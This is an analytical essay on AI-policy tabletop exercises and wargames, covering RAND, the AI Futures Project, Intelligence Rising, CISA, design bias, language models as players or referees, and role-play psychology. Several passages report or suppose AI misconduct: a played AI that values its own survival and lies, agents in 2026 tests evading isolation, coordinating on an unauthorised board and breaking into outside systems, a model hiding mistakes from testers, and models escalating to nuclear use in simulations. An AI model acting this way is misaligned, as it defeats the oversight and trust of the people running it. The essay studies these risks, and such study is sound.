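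The report by Sytsma and colleagues on 26 games deals with economic disruption. It combines an economic crisis scenario with another for business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. They also feared the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. The players were informed, but they had just spent two hours in a scenario about economic disruption, and estimating how many jobs are at risk would require other methods.

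The four reports together cover 46 sessions. Rich Girven, who helps to run the programme, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios by late 2025, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours per session, that is at least 700 players, or 13 to 14 per session, counting repeat players each time they played. RAND's page about the "Day After" AGI Games now refers to "hundreds" of simulations for policymakers, business leaders, academics and international partners, and few other AI exercises have reached as many people.

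Girven describes the sessions as a growing body of evidence on how people reason under deep uncertainty, including how the quality of their decisions changes as technology speeds up. The claim about reasoning is fair, since the notes record a great deal of it. Assessing the quality of decisions would require a standard for good ones, which the exercises don't provide because they end after two hours with no outcome.

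### Month by month to superintelligence

RAND's players see only the middle of a crisis. The AI Futures Project runs a longer exercise, in which players go through the months when AI advances from very capable to far beyond human ability. It developed alongside *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of a race that produces superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The group has run the exercise more than 30 times, and each game takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. They have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists, though the group doesn't say how many of each.

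The game began in April 2027 of that scenario. An American company has just built an AI that is better at programming than any person. China has stolen a copy and is running it, and both sides are using AI to speed up their research. The designers chose this moment because it was the last point in their scenario that felt anything like a solid prediction. They thought governments were unlikely to make a major intervention before then and would consider extreme measures afterwards.

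In the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* announced by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, the scenario opens in January 2028, when a leading American company has an AI that can work like a remote employee. Players take the parts of the US government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. They are supposed to do what their characters realistically would, given their knowledge and incentives. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, settles contested actions and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain.

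Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months. A session of three to four hours has room for six to eight turns, or six months to two years of game time, so a whole game can fit inside a single turn of Intelligence Rising. A government in Intelligence Rising might use a turn to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections, but in this exercise it may have a month before the AI is noticeably more capable.

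The biggest difference in the AI Futures exercise is that a person plays the AI. In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll decides whether a transformative system is safe, and in the Robot Insurgency, the AI is silent and follows RAND's script. In the AI Futures exercise, players can bargain with the AI or trust it, and can find out too late that it was lying.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in one session. A dozen people sat around a conference table, playing roles that included the president, the White House chief of staff and the entire AI safety community. Adler first rolled dice to determine the AI's values, because the organisers believe that nobody yet knows how to make an AI behave as its makers want. The dice made the AI somewhat selfish but not evil. If it had to choose between its own survival and what was right for humanity,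 it would choose survival. In every half-hour round it became more capable, including at training even more powerful AIs.

Adler recognized that a human playing this part cannot think of the plans a superintelligence would. The game may therefore make a hostile AI look easier to beat than it would be. It could also exaggerate the danger. A person told to play a selfish machine in front of a dozen people who came to see what happens has good reason to look for a chance to betray them, and a real system with the same flaw might not. Still, the other players face an opponent who reacts to them, which is closer to the real worry than a safety roll is.

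Adler was already among the researchers who think that nobody knows how to control such systems. The session gave Adler a view of the problem from the machine's side. The account is thoughtful, but it comes from one person who was worried about AI beforehand.

Most games end with the development of superintelligence. Sometimes governments are "asleep at the wheel" and let the leading company take power. The AI sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't. Cyberattacks happen in every game, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have led to a third world war. The AI Futures Project finds this variety useful for its own thinking, and more than a dozen of the exercises, with hundreds of people, informed its scenario *AI 2027*. The exercise can therefore influence people who read the scenario but have never played.

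### A day in Ottawa and a private rehearsal

Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, tried a slower format. On 26 March 2025 it held a full-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people came, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a day of small-group discussions about possible futures, so the workshop is a borderline case of role-play.

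Participants received a background paper in advance and considered five versions of the year 2030. In the mildest, AI has hardly improved, but criminals and terrorists misuse what exists. In the next, AI is much better and people are gradually handing over their decisions to it. In the other three, superintelligence exists and is controlled by several rivals, one actor, or nobody. The organisers asked people to consider what they would do in each future, regardless of how likely it was. An official who finds superintelligence far-fetched can still do useful work on the first two scenarios, which is harder in an exercise built around a single catastrophe.

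Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort the resulting policies into two groups. "No regrets" measures, such as monitoring AI incidents, would help in most of the futures. "Necessary bets", such as being able to stop anyone in the world from building superintelligence, matter mainly in one. They argue for starting on both now, and they deliberately did not limit themselves to what is politically feasible. They also recommend preventing AGI anywhere until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. Participants could comment on a draft, but the conclusions don't necessarily reflect their views, so they aren't evidence that the Canadian security officials who took part in Ottawa came to support a worldwide halt.

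AI companies also rehearse for crises, but their executives are asking how to survive the blame. According to Curi, the executives planning for the day after a disaster expect a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water, much like the first turn of the Robot Insurgency. They expect Democrats to try to shut down AI quickly but struggle, because many members of Congress don't understand the technology, the economy depends heavily on building AI infrastructure, and no law can recall the capable models that people can already download. OpenAI told Curi that it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable.

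Such planning gives companies a head start if lawmakers want a bill within days of a disaster, which is a good reason for officials and legislators to rehearse too.

### Whether an exercise has changed a decision

Sitting legislators seldom take part. The clearest exception is the July 2026 war game about Taiwan for members of the US House. AI was one weapon in a military confrontation in that game, so the members did not practice governing the technology. The AI Futures Project has reached Congress through staffers, who may have more time for a four-hour game and who do much of the work on legislation.

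The best-documented effect on policy comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks and infrastructure. In June 2024 it gathered more than 50 AI experts from the US government, other governments and companies for a four-hour tabletop exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes this exercise, the first joint American one about a cyberattack on a critical AI system. Amazon Web Services and Palantir also sent people. CISA kept the details of the simulated incident secret, but CISA official Clayton Romans said it drew on threats the agency was already seeing.

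CISA later held another exercise and produced its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily report attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them, and what the agency may do with the information. The agency's director, Jen Easterly, said in a statement that about 150 specialists who took part in the two exercises had shaped the playbook.

This is a real connection between an exercise and a government document, but a limited one. Easterly was announcing the playbook and had good reason to praise its contributors. CISA was already planning to write it when the first exercise took place, so the exercises influenced its contents but did not prompt its creation. Measuring that influence would require comparing drafts from before and after the exercises. The playbook is also voluntary, and it concerns the security of AI systems, which is much less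 contentious than whether to slow their development.

RAND's exercises could have had less visible effects. A civil servant who discovers a gap during a session may fix it the following month without mentioning the game, and a cabinet department has no reason to publicise that it lacked a plan. But there would also be no reports of changes if the players had done nothing afterwards.

CISA's exercise had one modest benefit that participants could see at once. Romans told Axios that it had helped the agency work out whom to call at the companies when an AI system comes under attack, and helped the companies work out whom to call in the government.

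## How scenarios and facilitators shape what players learn

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, China was innocent because RAND wrote it that way. In every exercise, someone decides such facts before the players arrive. After a few hours of absorbing play, players may no longer notice which lessons came from the group's choices and which came from the designer.

### Where the designer's beliefs get in

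The scenario fixes how fast AI improves and what goes wrong with it. The designers of Intelligence Rising deliberately made AI progress fast. RAND wanted one scenario to cover both AI-assisted cyberattacks and the loss of control over AI, and Smith and colleagues write that the team "chose to lean into" loss of control. The team thought the harm could be very large, although they found it unclear how it might come about. Both choices are defensible, but they keep players from discovering that progress stalls for a decade, or that the rogue agents are easy to switch off.

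The choice of roles determines whose problems come up. Everyone in the Robot Insurgency played a senior official, so when two of the groups worried that the public might panic, no player could speak for the public.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues defend a small cast by arguing that a few companies and states hold most of the power over AI, so adding other actors might change little in reality. They cite the early free-form games, in which other roles seldom affected the outcome. But a facilitator decided what a health ministry or a campaign group could achieve in those games. A strike, boycott or court order could matter only if the facilitator let it, so the games' outcomes are weak evidence that such actions don't matter in the real world.

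The missing roles are a particular problem for AI ethics because no one plays, for example, an applicant rejected by a hiring program. The facilitators noticed that players discussed privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first turns and catastrophic risks later. They take this as a sign that the game broadens players' perspectives, but it could also narrow them. The technology tree ends in systems that may kill everyone, so a player still working on data protection in the last turn looks out of date. The study's examples of slow government include players who keep focusing on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons while companies pursue transformative AI. Players could easily conclude that discrimination is a problem for beginners, although only the order of events in the game supports that conclusion.

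Adjudication is harder to notice because players receive rulings as news within the game. In Paris, Gruetzemacher ruled that the American chip ban had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. A specialist might have disputed this, but the players had to continue as if it were true. Most decisions in Intelligence Rising are open-ended actions like that ban. The facilitators also differ over how to resolve an attempt to nationalise a company and how to decide whether an advanced system is safe.

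Larger wargames sometimes use a "white cell", one or more people whose only job is to adjudicate, partly so that players needn't depend on the person running the session. Of the 43 Intelligence Rising games that its designers reviewed, 33 had a single facilitator.

### What three facilitators remember of 43 games

That review, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues published in *Futures*, is the fullest account of what happens when people repeatedly play a game about AI. It covers almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. It relies on the recollections of the three senior facilitators, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, rather than data from players.

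A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any games, led a structured elicitation, a procedure for drawing out and combining expert judgement. Saeri first reminded each facilitator of the games they had run. Each facilitator then separately listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to hear about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the game had changed the facilitator's views. They then put all the answers on virtual sticky notes, grouped them and agreed on a label for each group.

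The list of games gives the type of group for each one.

| Type of group | Games |
|---|---:|
| Think tanks and other non-governmental organisations | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| Conferences | 5 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

None of the categories is a government body. All five conference games took place at events for effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and many of whose members worry about an AI catastrophe. These games had 20 to 60 players, compared with 8 to 12 in most of the others. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and at most four games had no such player. The facilitators found their groups mostly by word of mouth, and the players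 tended to be young, educated, affluent and from Europe or North America.

The facilitators remember a lot of spying, with teams hacking one another for research secrets in almost every kind of game. Most teams behaved honourably in public but used underhanded tactics in private. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly, and when one did, at least one signatory usually broke it. In quite a few games, the side about to lose the race attacked the leader. Taiwan came up often but rarely decided the outcome. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it and made everyone more suspicious.

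In almost every game, some player championed AI safety, and companies spent a good deal of time telling governments how important it was. Yet no team delayed deploying transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all the games. Outcomes were better when states coordinated, or when players paused development before anyone had reached AGI.

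### Which patterns the rules produced

Some of these patterns reflect the rules more than players' choices. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies outpaced governments in most games, but the rules make this the default unless governments act early. The result therefore shows only that the people playing governments seldom did so. Similarly, global stability typically fell from seven to two or three by the fourth turn, partly because unsolved problems lower it automatically.

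The dice are an even clearer example of how a game's design shapes what players learn. The review points out that a roll decided humanity's fate in virtually all the games that ended in a race, and says that everyone should find this unacceptable. The moral objection to leaving survival to luck is fair, but the dice were the designers' choice. The facilitator typically still rolls even when every team keeps a treaty and nobody deploys until the system seems very safe.

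The facilitators also found China more consistent than the United States, whose elections often upset earlier agreements. But the American team faces an election roll every two turns, and the review describes no similar risk for the Chinese team. Most of the people playing China were presumably Europeans or Americans. The facilitators warn that a confident portrayal of a country may be inaccurate, and that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other. Officials should therefore be very cautious about drawing conclusions about Beijing from these games.

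Other patterns came less from the rules. The players representing China and the Chinese company spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. Players also resisted the facilitators' idea that a single company might grow rich enough to control the future.

The refusal to delay deployment is the most interesting pattern, because players were free to delay and many already worried about AI safety. But the rules also encourage them to deploy. Teams often reach transformative AI on the last turn, when waiting means giving up the win and there is no later turn in which they could benefit from having waited. A real company that waited six months would still exist afterward. To separate players' attitudes from the pressure of the ending, a facilitator could hide which turn will be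 the last.

The evidence for all these patterns has gaps, which the review mostly acknowledges. Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, but did so for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games. Much of the other evidence depends on memory, in some cases of a session almost four years earlier, and a dramatic betrayal is easier to remember than uneventful, successful regulation. The three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper, regularly exchanged lessons while running sessions, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

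### The persuasion objection

If designers build a game to produce an AI race, the game can't be evidence that races happen in the real world. Suppose the rules lead to a race nine times out of ten, whatever the real world is like. Then watching one race, or 43, shouldn't change a player's estimate of the real danger. If the player leaves more worried anyway, the game has persuaded them without giving them any evidence about that danger.

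The designers write that they both designed and facilitated the game, "thus both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions", and they give raising awareness of catastrophic risks as one of its two purposes. Perrigo made a similar point about the Paris session.

Wargamers have related worries about their field in general. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found that most of the games they reviewed that claim to work like scientific experiments had not run enough control games or properly accounted for error and bias. They also say that games give players a strong bias towards action. This matters for AI exercises because a team that has waited half an hour for its turn will want to act, whereas a real government can leave a proposal in committee for a year.

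League and Dawson's own experiment shows how much a designer's choice can matter. They had AI models play two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The countries avoided war, and did so again when one country, Red, received extra tactical nuclear weapons. In both versions, the players set their own goals. When League and Dawson explicitly told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times and the players weren't human, so the experiment is weak evidence of how real leaders would act. But it suggests that when a game sets victory conditions, those conditions may be why its players fight to win.

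The objection shows that these games can't be used as forecasts. It is less damaging to the more modest claim that people who face certain incentives tend to race even when they would rather not. Economists use simple models to make the same kind of claim. But applying the lesson to real companies requires evidence from outside the game that those companies face similar incentives.

Organisers can reply that they disclose their assumptions, as the team behind Intelligence Rising did in its early debriefs. This is worth doing, but it comes after hours of vivid experience, and designers can disclose only the assumptions they know they are making. Players who know the assumptions may still be swayed by the results. In the review, the facilitators say that running the game has significantly increased their own concern about an AI race, and especially about a war over AI, even though they wrote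 its assumptions themselves.

Varying the scenario is, in principle, a much better reply. If players still race when AI advances slowly, when nobody can win alone and when rivals can inspect each other, then speed, victory conditions and secrecy can't be causing the races. The Ottawa workshop took a step in this direction by using five futures, but it compared policies rather than players' behaviour. Intelligence Rising kept its core rules essentially unchanged throughout the review period.

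Testing how a game's assumptions affect its outcomes takes many sessions. Suppose a designer suspects that a race occurs in 90% of games under the usual rules but only 60% under slower progress. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the designer would need about 32 games of each version. That makes 64 four-hour sessions with comparable players, whereas three facilitators took nearly four years to run 43. League and Dawson think that controlling all the important variables would take more human games than even a well-funded programme could run. A designer could still test one assumption at a time, starting with the one that critics find hardest to accept.

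Players can also contest rulings, as Avin and colleagues invited them to do in the early debriefs. An experienced legislator can correct a facilitator about Congress but is poorly placed to dispute a ruling that a model has learned to improve itself. Many Intelligence Rising players could dispute it, but so many come from the same professional circles as the facilitators that they may share the assumption behind it. The chance to contest rulings therefore helps newcomers least, though they are the players an awareness exercise most needs to treat fairly.

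### What the break-ins of 2026 confirm

Real events can test a scenario in a way that more play can't. RAND ran the Robot Insurgency in spring 2025 and set it in late 2025 or early 2026. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given them internet access.

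A player can therefore no longer dismiss the idea that many agents might escape their restrictions and attack an outside system together. RAND's timing was also off by only a few months. The rest of its scenario remains much more extreme than what happened, with deaths, captured factories and agents that nobody can control. METR thought the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. That motive is more mundane than those of RAND's silent insurgents, and more useful to an official because it suggests looking at how companies test their systems.

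Intelligence Rising represents this kind of incident poorly. In the game, the teams do the hacking, and the crucial safety roll comes when somebody deploys transformative AI, whereas the real agents misbehaved much earlier, during testing. The incidents support the scenarios' assumptions about AI more than their assumptions about politics, because they don't show whether rival companies or governments would cooperate after such a warning.

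### Who pays for the exercises

RAND says it initiated and conducted the Robot Insurgency research independently, using operating income and gifts. Smith and colleagues name eight donors: Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments and Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse. Several of them, including Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says its donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations".

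The results give no particular reason to doubt this. Players in the Chinese moonshot scenario, for instance, disagreed about whether to slow down, which a donor seeking support for caution is unlikely to have wanted. But RAND's statement concerns findings and recommendations, and money can also affect which subjects get studied. Donors who worry about AGI support a centre that studies it, so even if nobody interferes with what the centre writes, officials spend two hours on rogue agents instead of, say, a welfare agency's faulty software.

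The Long Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's future, initially funded the research on the 43 games, and Ramana Kumar later supported it with a donation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list 22 of the games as paid and 21 as unpaid. Facilitators received a fixed rate for games with paying clients and often waived it. They had no direct financial reason to make a particular game frightening, though anyone who sells workshops has some interest in making them memorable. Science 2030 involved a closer tie than any of these, because Google DeepMind, a company with products in the field, helped design it.

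### Language models as players and referees

Good facilitators are scarce. *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (Journal of Defense Modeling and Simulation, 2026) describes a similar shortage in the armed forces. If a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could run a session, a school or town council could play without waiting for one of the few specialists. A designer could also complete the 64 games needed to test one assumption.

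People have already begun to use AI in wargames and role-playing games. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that rigid wargames with slow adjudication had produced mixed results in the college's course on China. A few seminars therefore tried a simpler tabletop exercise in which language models sped up the rulings. In December 2026, Wargaming Weekly's *Am I ready to run NATO after playing these AI-powered solo wargames?* reviewed a series of national security games that a person can play alone against an AI. *CriticaLLM* (2026) presents a fully automated game master for fantasy-style role-playing games, which uses a language model as a judge to check that players follow the rules and that the story stays consistent.

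An automated referee must also reject actions that the rules don't allow. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tests this in a horror role-playing game, with players phrasing their actions persuasively to try to get rulings that the rules don't allow. Averaged across models, the referees failed in 8.4% to 10.4% of cases, depending on the story's setting, and some models did much worse than others. A game of Intelligence Rising with four teams, two actions per team each turn and four turns requires 32 rulings. At a 9% failure rate, and if every player argued like those in the test, about three of those rulings would be wrong, and the chance of a game without errors would be about 5%.

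Human umpires also give in to players, as the Prussians found when a player outranked the umpire. Call of Cthulhu has written rules, so a researcher can tell when the referee has made a mistake, but no rulebook covers what China would do when a player announces a treaty on AI inspections. A model could give a fluent, confident ruling on that, and the people at the table might not recognise it as a guess.

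Language models raise different problems as players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had five models play countries in simulated conflicts. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to start arms races. Newer models played out nuclear crises in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), and League and Dawson report that they used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of those simulations. The models in League and Dawson's own work found peaceful ways out until one side was ordered to win.

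Nobody yet knows why the results differ. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie (2026), in an essay for War on the Rocks, blame the models' training text, which contains much more about deterrence and coercion than about de-escalation. League and Dawson suspect the objectives that designers give players. They admit that their experiment can't settle the question, partly because it differed from Payne's in two ways at once, since the models had no set goals and could make any move instead of choosing from a menu. An AI exercise played by models would have the same ambiguity. If the simulated presidents raced, the cause might be the situation, the victory conditions or articles about an AI race in the training data.

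Panda and Reddie's more basic point is that models playing wargames provide data about models, not about the human behaviour that drives conflicts. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Margo Cohen (2026) goes further, arguing that even a model that could mirror human decisions would not capture how weird people are. As early as 1979, Brewer and Blair warned that computer simulations of crisis decisions might mislead policymakers because they miss the complexity of real ones (cited in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, 2024).

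Riedl and Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, name five ways in which wargames that use language models can fail. The examples here apply their terms to AI exercises:

- Decision laundering: a minister defends a choice already made by pointing out that "the simulation" recommended it.
- Adjudication opacity: a treaty collapses and no player can find out why the model ruled that way.
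- Role collapse: the models playing Washington, Beijing and a technology company all begin to reason like the same helpful assistant.
- Escalation through adjudication: the players act cautiously, but the referee keeps turning their moves into crises.
- Failure of strategic imagination: the model offers only familiar options, so nobody meets the surprise that the exercise was supposed to provide.

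Riedl and Matlin conclude that no such game should inform planning, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument, open to inspection, that the system is safe for that use. An exercise meant to change officials' minds about AI is also meant to inform policy, at least indirectly, so its organisers can't exempt themselves just because a classroom game has lower stakes than a war plan.

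For now, it is sensible to have the model assist a human facilitator. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), an article by a wargaming practitioner, assigns AI to draft the scenario, play the opponent, take notes and propose rulings. A person makes the final ruling and later separates real insights from accidents of the game's design. Separating them is hard even for people who didn't build the game, and a model that had written the scenario and judged the moves would be no more independent of the game than the facilitators of Intelligence Rising were.

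A language model is an obvious candidate for one role, that of the advanced AI. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a person such as Adler plays this role and has to imagine what the AI would do. The complaint that a model's moves reveal more about models than about people would be a reason to use a model here.

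## How playing a role may change a player's mind

An awareness exercise works only if players leave understanding more than when they arrived, whether a person or a language model runs the session. Organisers usually credit gains in understanding to the whole experience, but psychologists have tested several parts of it separately, mostly on students and with topics far from AI.

A simple race scenario illustrates each part. An American and a Chinese company are both close to releasing an AI that can do most scientific research on its own. The American company's safety team finds that its model sometimes hides mistakes from testers, and asks for three months to find out why. A transport official who knows little about AI plays the company's chief executive. The official refuses the delay and persuades the president not to intervene. The facilitator then rolls a six-sided die to determine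 whether the model is unsafe, which it is on a 1 or 2. The roll is a 2, so humanity loses control of the AI.

### Taking up an assigned position

The official may have arrived believing that companies rush because they are greedy, but now has to make the company's case. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, tested the effect of this kind of assignment. In the main experiment, 50 students said whether a college education should be general or specialised, and learned which side they would defend in an essay. They then judged ten arguments, five for each side. Students who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the arguments for it and rejected the rest. Those who expected to defend the opposite view accepted about as many arguments from one side as from the other.

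Opinions also differed by assignment before the students wrote anything. Among those who initially favoured general education, students assigned to defend specialised education ended at 10.2 on a 20-point scale, where higher scores favoured specialisation, while students assigned to defend their own view ended at 6.9. Part of this gap could come from the second group becoming more committed to general education rather than the first group becoming less so.

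An official who gives the chief executive's reasons a fair hearing will understand the race better. But Greenwald's students had little at stake in the question, and nobody checked whether the effect outlasted the session. The students also never played a role, so if preparing to argue is enough, an organiser could get the same benefit by asking officials to write a page defending the company.

People who hold a role for longer can change more. In the 1950s, Seymour Lieberman surveyed 2,354 factory workers, 23 of whom later became foremen and 35 of whom became union stewards. *Effects of Emotional Role-Playing in Modifying Study Habits and Attitude* (Joseph, 1970), a thesis that reviews the early experiments, reports that the new foremen moved towards management's views and the new stewards towards the union's, although neither group had been unusually friendly to that side beforehand. Foremen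 who later lost the job tended to go back to their old opinions. A real promotion also brings different work and different colleagues, so the study can't isolate the effect of the role. It does suggest that a view someone picks up while playing a chief executive for an afternoon may not last after the game.

### Making a choice and facing the result

The official learns within minutes whether refusing a delay was a mistake, while a real executive might wait years to find out. An experiment by W. A. Scott, which Joseph also describes, suggests that such results affect what people believe. Scott had 72 people debate subjects such as compulsory military training, each arguing against their own opinion. Half of them then won a vote on who had debated better. The winners moved towards the position they had argued for, while the losers did not change significantly.

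Scott had fixed the votes in advance, so the winners changed their minds because of a result that had nothing to do with the arguments. The official could be misled in the same way by the die, which had a two-in-three chance of coming up safe. After a safe roll, the official might have concluded that refusing the delay was good judgement, although the decision and the reasons for it would have been the same.

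Making choices can also show players how a series of sensible steps can lead to a foolish result. In a dollar auction, the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the two highest bidders both pay what they bid. Someone who has bid 99 cents and hears a rival bid a dollar will lose 99 cents by stopping, but only one cent by winning at $1.01. At Harvard Business School, one such auction had reached $3.10 when the organisers ended it. The bidders felt the pressure of a race for themselves, which they couldn't have done by reading about one. The auction didn't test whether they would stay out of the next race.

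### Feeling the stakes

Players often say that a game gave them a visceral sense of the danger. The best evidence that this feeling can matter comes from a 1965 experiment on smoking by Irving Janis and Leon Mann. They had noticed that people sometimes gave up cigarettes after meeting someone with cancer, and thought this happened because the danger no longer seemed remote. They recruited 26 women aged 18 to 23 and asked 14 of them to play a patient who learns that she has lung cancer. The scenes included waiting for the doctor, hearing the diagnosis, and thinking aloud while the doctor phoned to find a hospital bed. The other women listened to a recording of a session.

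According to Joseph, those who played the patient changed both their attitudes and their smoking significantly more than those who listened. Since both groups heard about the same frightening events, the difference probably came from acting them out. Greenwald also cites later studies, including one by Mann and Janis, in which role-play persuaded people for longer than a message they only heard or read.

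This is encouraging for an organiser who wants officials to take AI seriously, but 26 people is a small sample. Smoking also differs from an AI race in two important ways. First, the link between smoking and cancer was already well supported, so the fear was justified, but the same method might frighten people just as effectively about something harmless. Second, each woman could reduce her own risk by giving up cigarettes. The transport official has no similar way to reduce the risk from AI, and fear may fade when people can't act on it.

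### Speaking for a view one doesn't hold

The official also has to persuade the president not to intervene. In 1954, Janis and Bert King tested whether arguing for a conclusion makes people more likely to believe it. They asked people to predict how many cinemas would be open in three years, how much meat would be on sale that year, and when scientists would find a cure for the common cold. About a month later, some participants presented a case on one of these subjects to others, while the rest only took in the same material. The speakers changed their opinions more than the others did on cinemas and meat. Both groups changed about equally on the cold cure, though speakers who changed their estimates tended to be more confident of the new ones.

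King and Janis then ran an experiment in 1956 to find the cause. Students received a message predicting that they would soon be drafted and would serve a year longer than current recruits. One group read it silently, another read it aloud, and a third read it and then improvised a talk. Only the improvisers became significantly more inclined to believe the message. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) concluded from the two studies that when people have to improvise a speech against their own opinion, their opinion shifts towards what they said.

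Later researchers had trouble confirming that improvisation was the reason. Stanley and Klausmeier failed to replicate the result in 1957. In 1962, Jonson and Stolurow found that people who improvised changed less than people who imitated someone else's improvisation. Philip Zimbardo found no link in 1965 between how well people improvised and how much their attitudes changed, and thought that effort might matter more. *Effect of situational and personality variables on improvisation and attitude change* also reports no relation between the two. Greenwald wrote in 1969 that the literature was mixed, but judged that the most recent studies favoured role-play over passive messages. It therefore seems likely that arguing for a view often makes people more sympathetic to it, but nobody has established why.

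This effect could work against an organiser who wants to spread concern about AI. Going by these experiments, an official who has spent an hour explaining why the company can't delay should find the company's view more attractive. The catastrophe should have the opposite effect, and experiments on speeches can't show which effect will be stronger. Casting the official as head of the safety team would remove this conflict, but it would also lose the fair hearing that Greenwald found.

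According to Joseph, Alvar Elbing's 1967 study found that people who played roles matching their opinions tended to become more extreme, while those who played the opposite side became more moderate. Someone who already worries about AI might therefore learn more by playing the chief executive than the safety researcher.

### Acting out a conflict together

According to forecasting research cited by Avin and colleagues, the official would probably predict the Chinese company's moves better by acting out the conflict than by only imagining the company's position. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) compared the two methods on nine real conflicts. Among people who only imagined each party's view, students predicted the real decision 33% of the time and a more expert group from a naval postgraduate school 31%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups of novices who acted out the conflicts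 reached the real decision 60% of the time.

This extended earlier work in which students who acted out a conflict did better at forecasting decisions than experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combined the results for eight conflicts. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

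| Conflict | Guessing | Students using their own judgement | Game theorists | Students acting it out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Artists' protest against a government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers' investment dispute | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
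| One employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Acting out the conflict produced the best forecasts in all eight cases. The most common outcome across several role-plays was correct for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. Before Green presented the research to various audiences, 77 of their members estimated how accurate each method would be. Their median guesses favored the game theorists, at 50% compared with 40% for student role-players.

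An AI race most resembles the 1975 dispute over the Euphrates, when Iraq and Syria were massing troops on their border. Role-players' forecasts for that dispute were 90% accurate, but it was also the conflict that game theorists predicted best. One international conflict is little evidence that role-play can predict another.

Critics raised several objections to the first results, published in 2002. Gary Bolton argued that designing a role-play itself requires game theory, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog summary of a commentary by George Wright. Somebody has to decide which parties matter and what they can do, and the accuracy of the forecast may depend largely on those choices. Paul Goodwin, and separately Ido Erev and colleagues, suggested that game theorists might do better on other kinds of conflict.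 Green (2002) replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* that such concerns did not threaten the main conclusion. Armstrong (2002) argued in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* that the biases in the study's design favoured game theory, though Armstrong was not a neutral judge and had long promoted role-play as a forecasting method.

To address the question of conflict types, Green added three cases of kinds that game theorists had chosen to study. The game theorists improved to 39% on these, but the role-players reached 63%. Green acknowledged other limits: the study covered only eight conflicts, there was no sign that the game theorists had built formal models, and most of the lists of possible decisions were written after the conflicts had ended. A list written before the end of an AI race might omit the real outcome.

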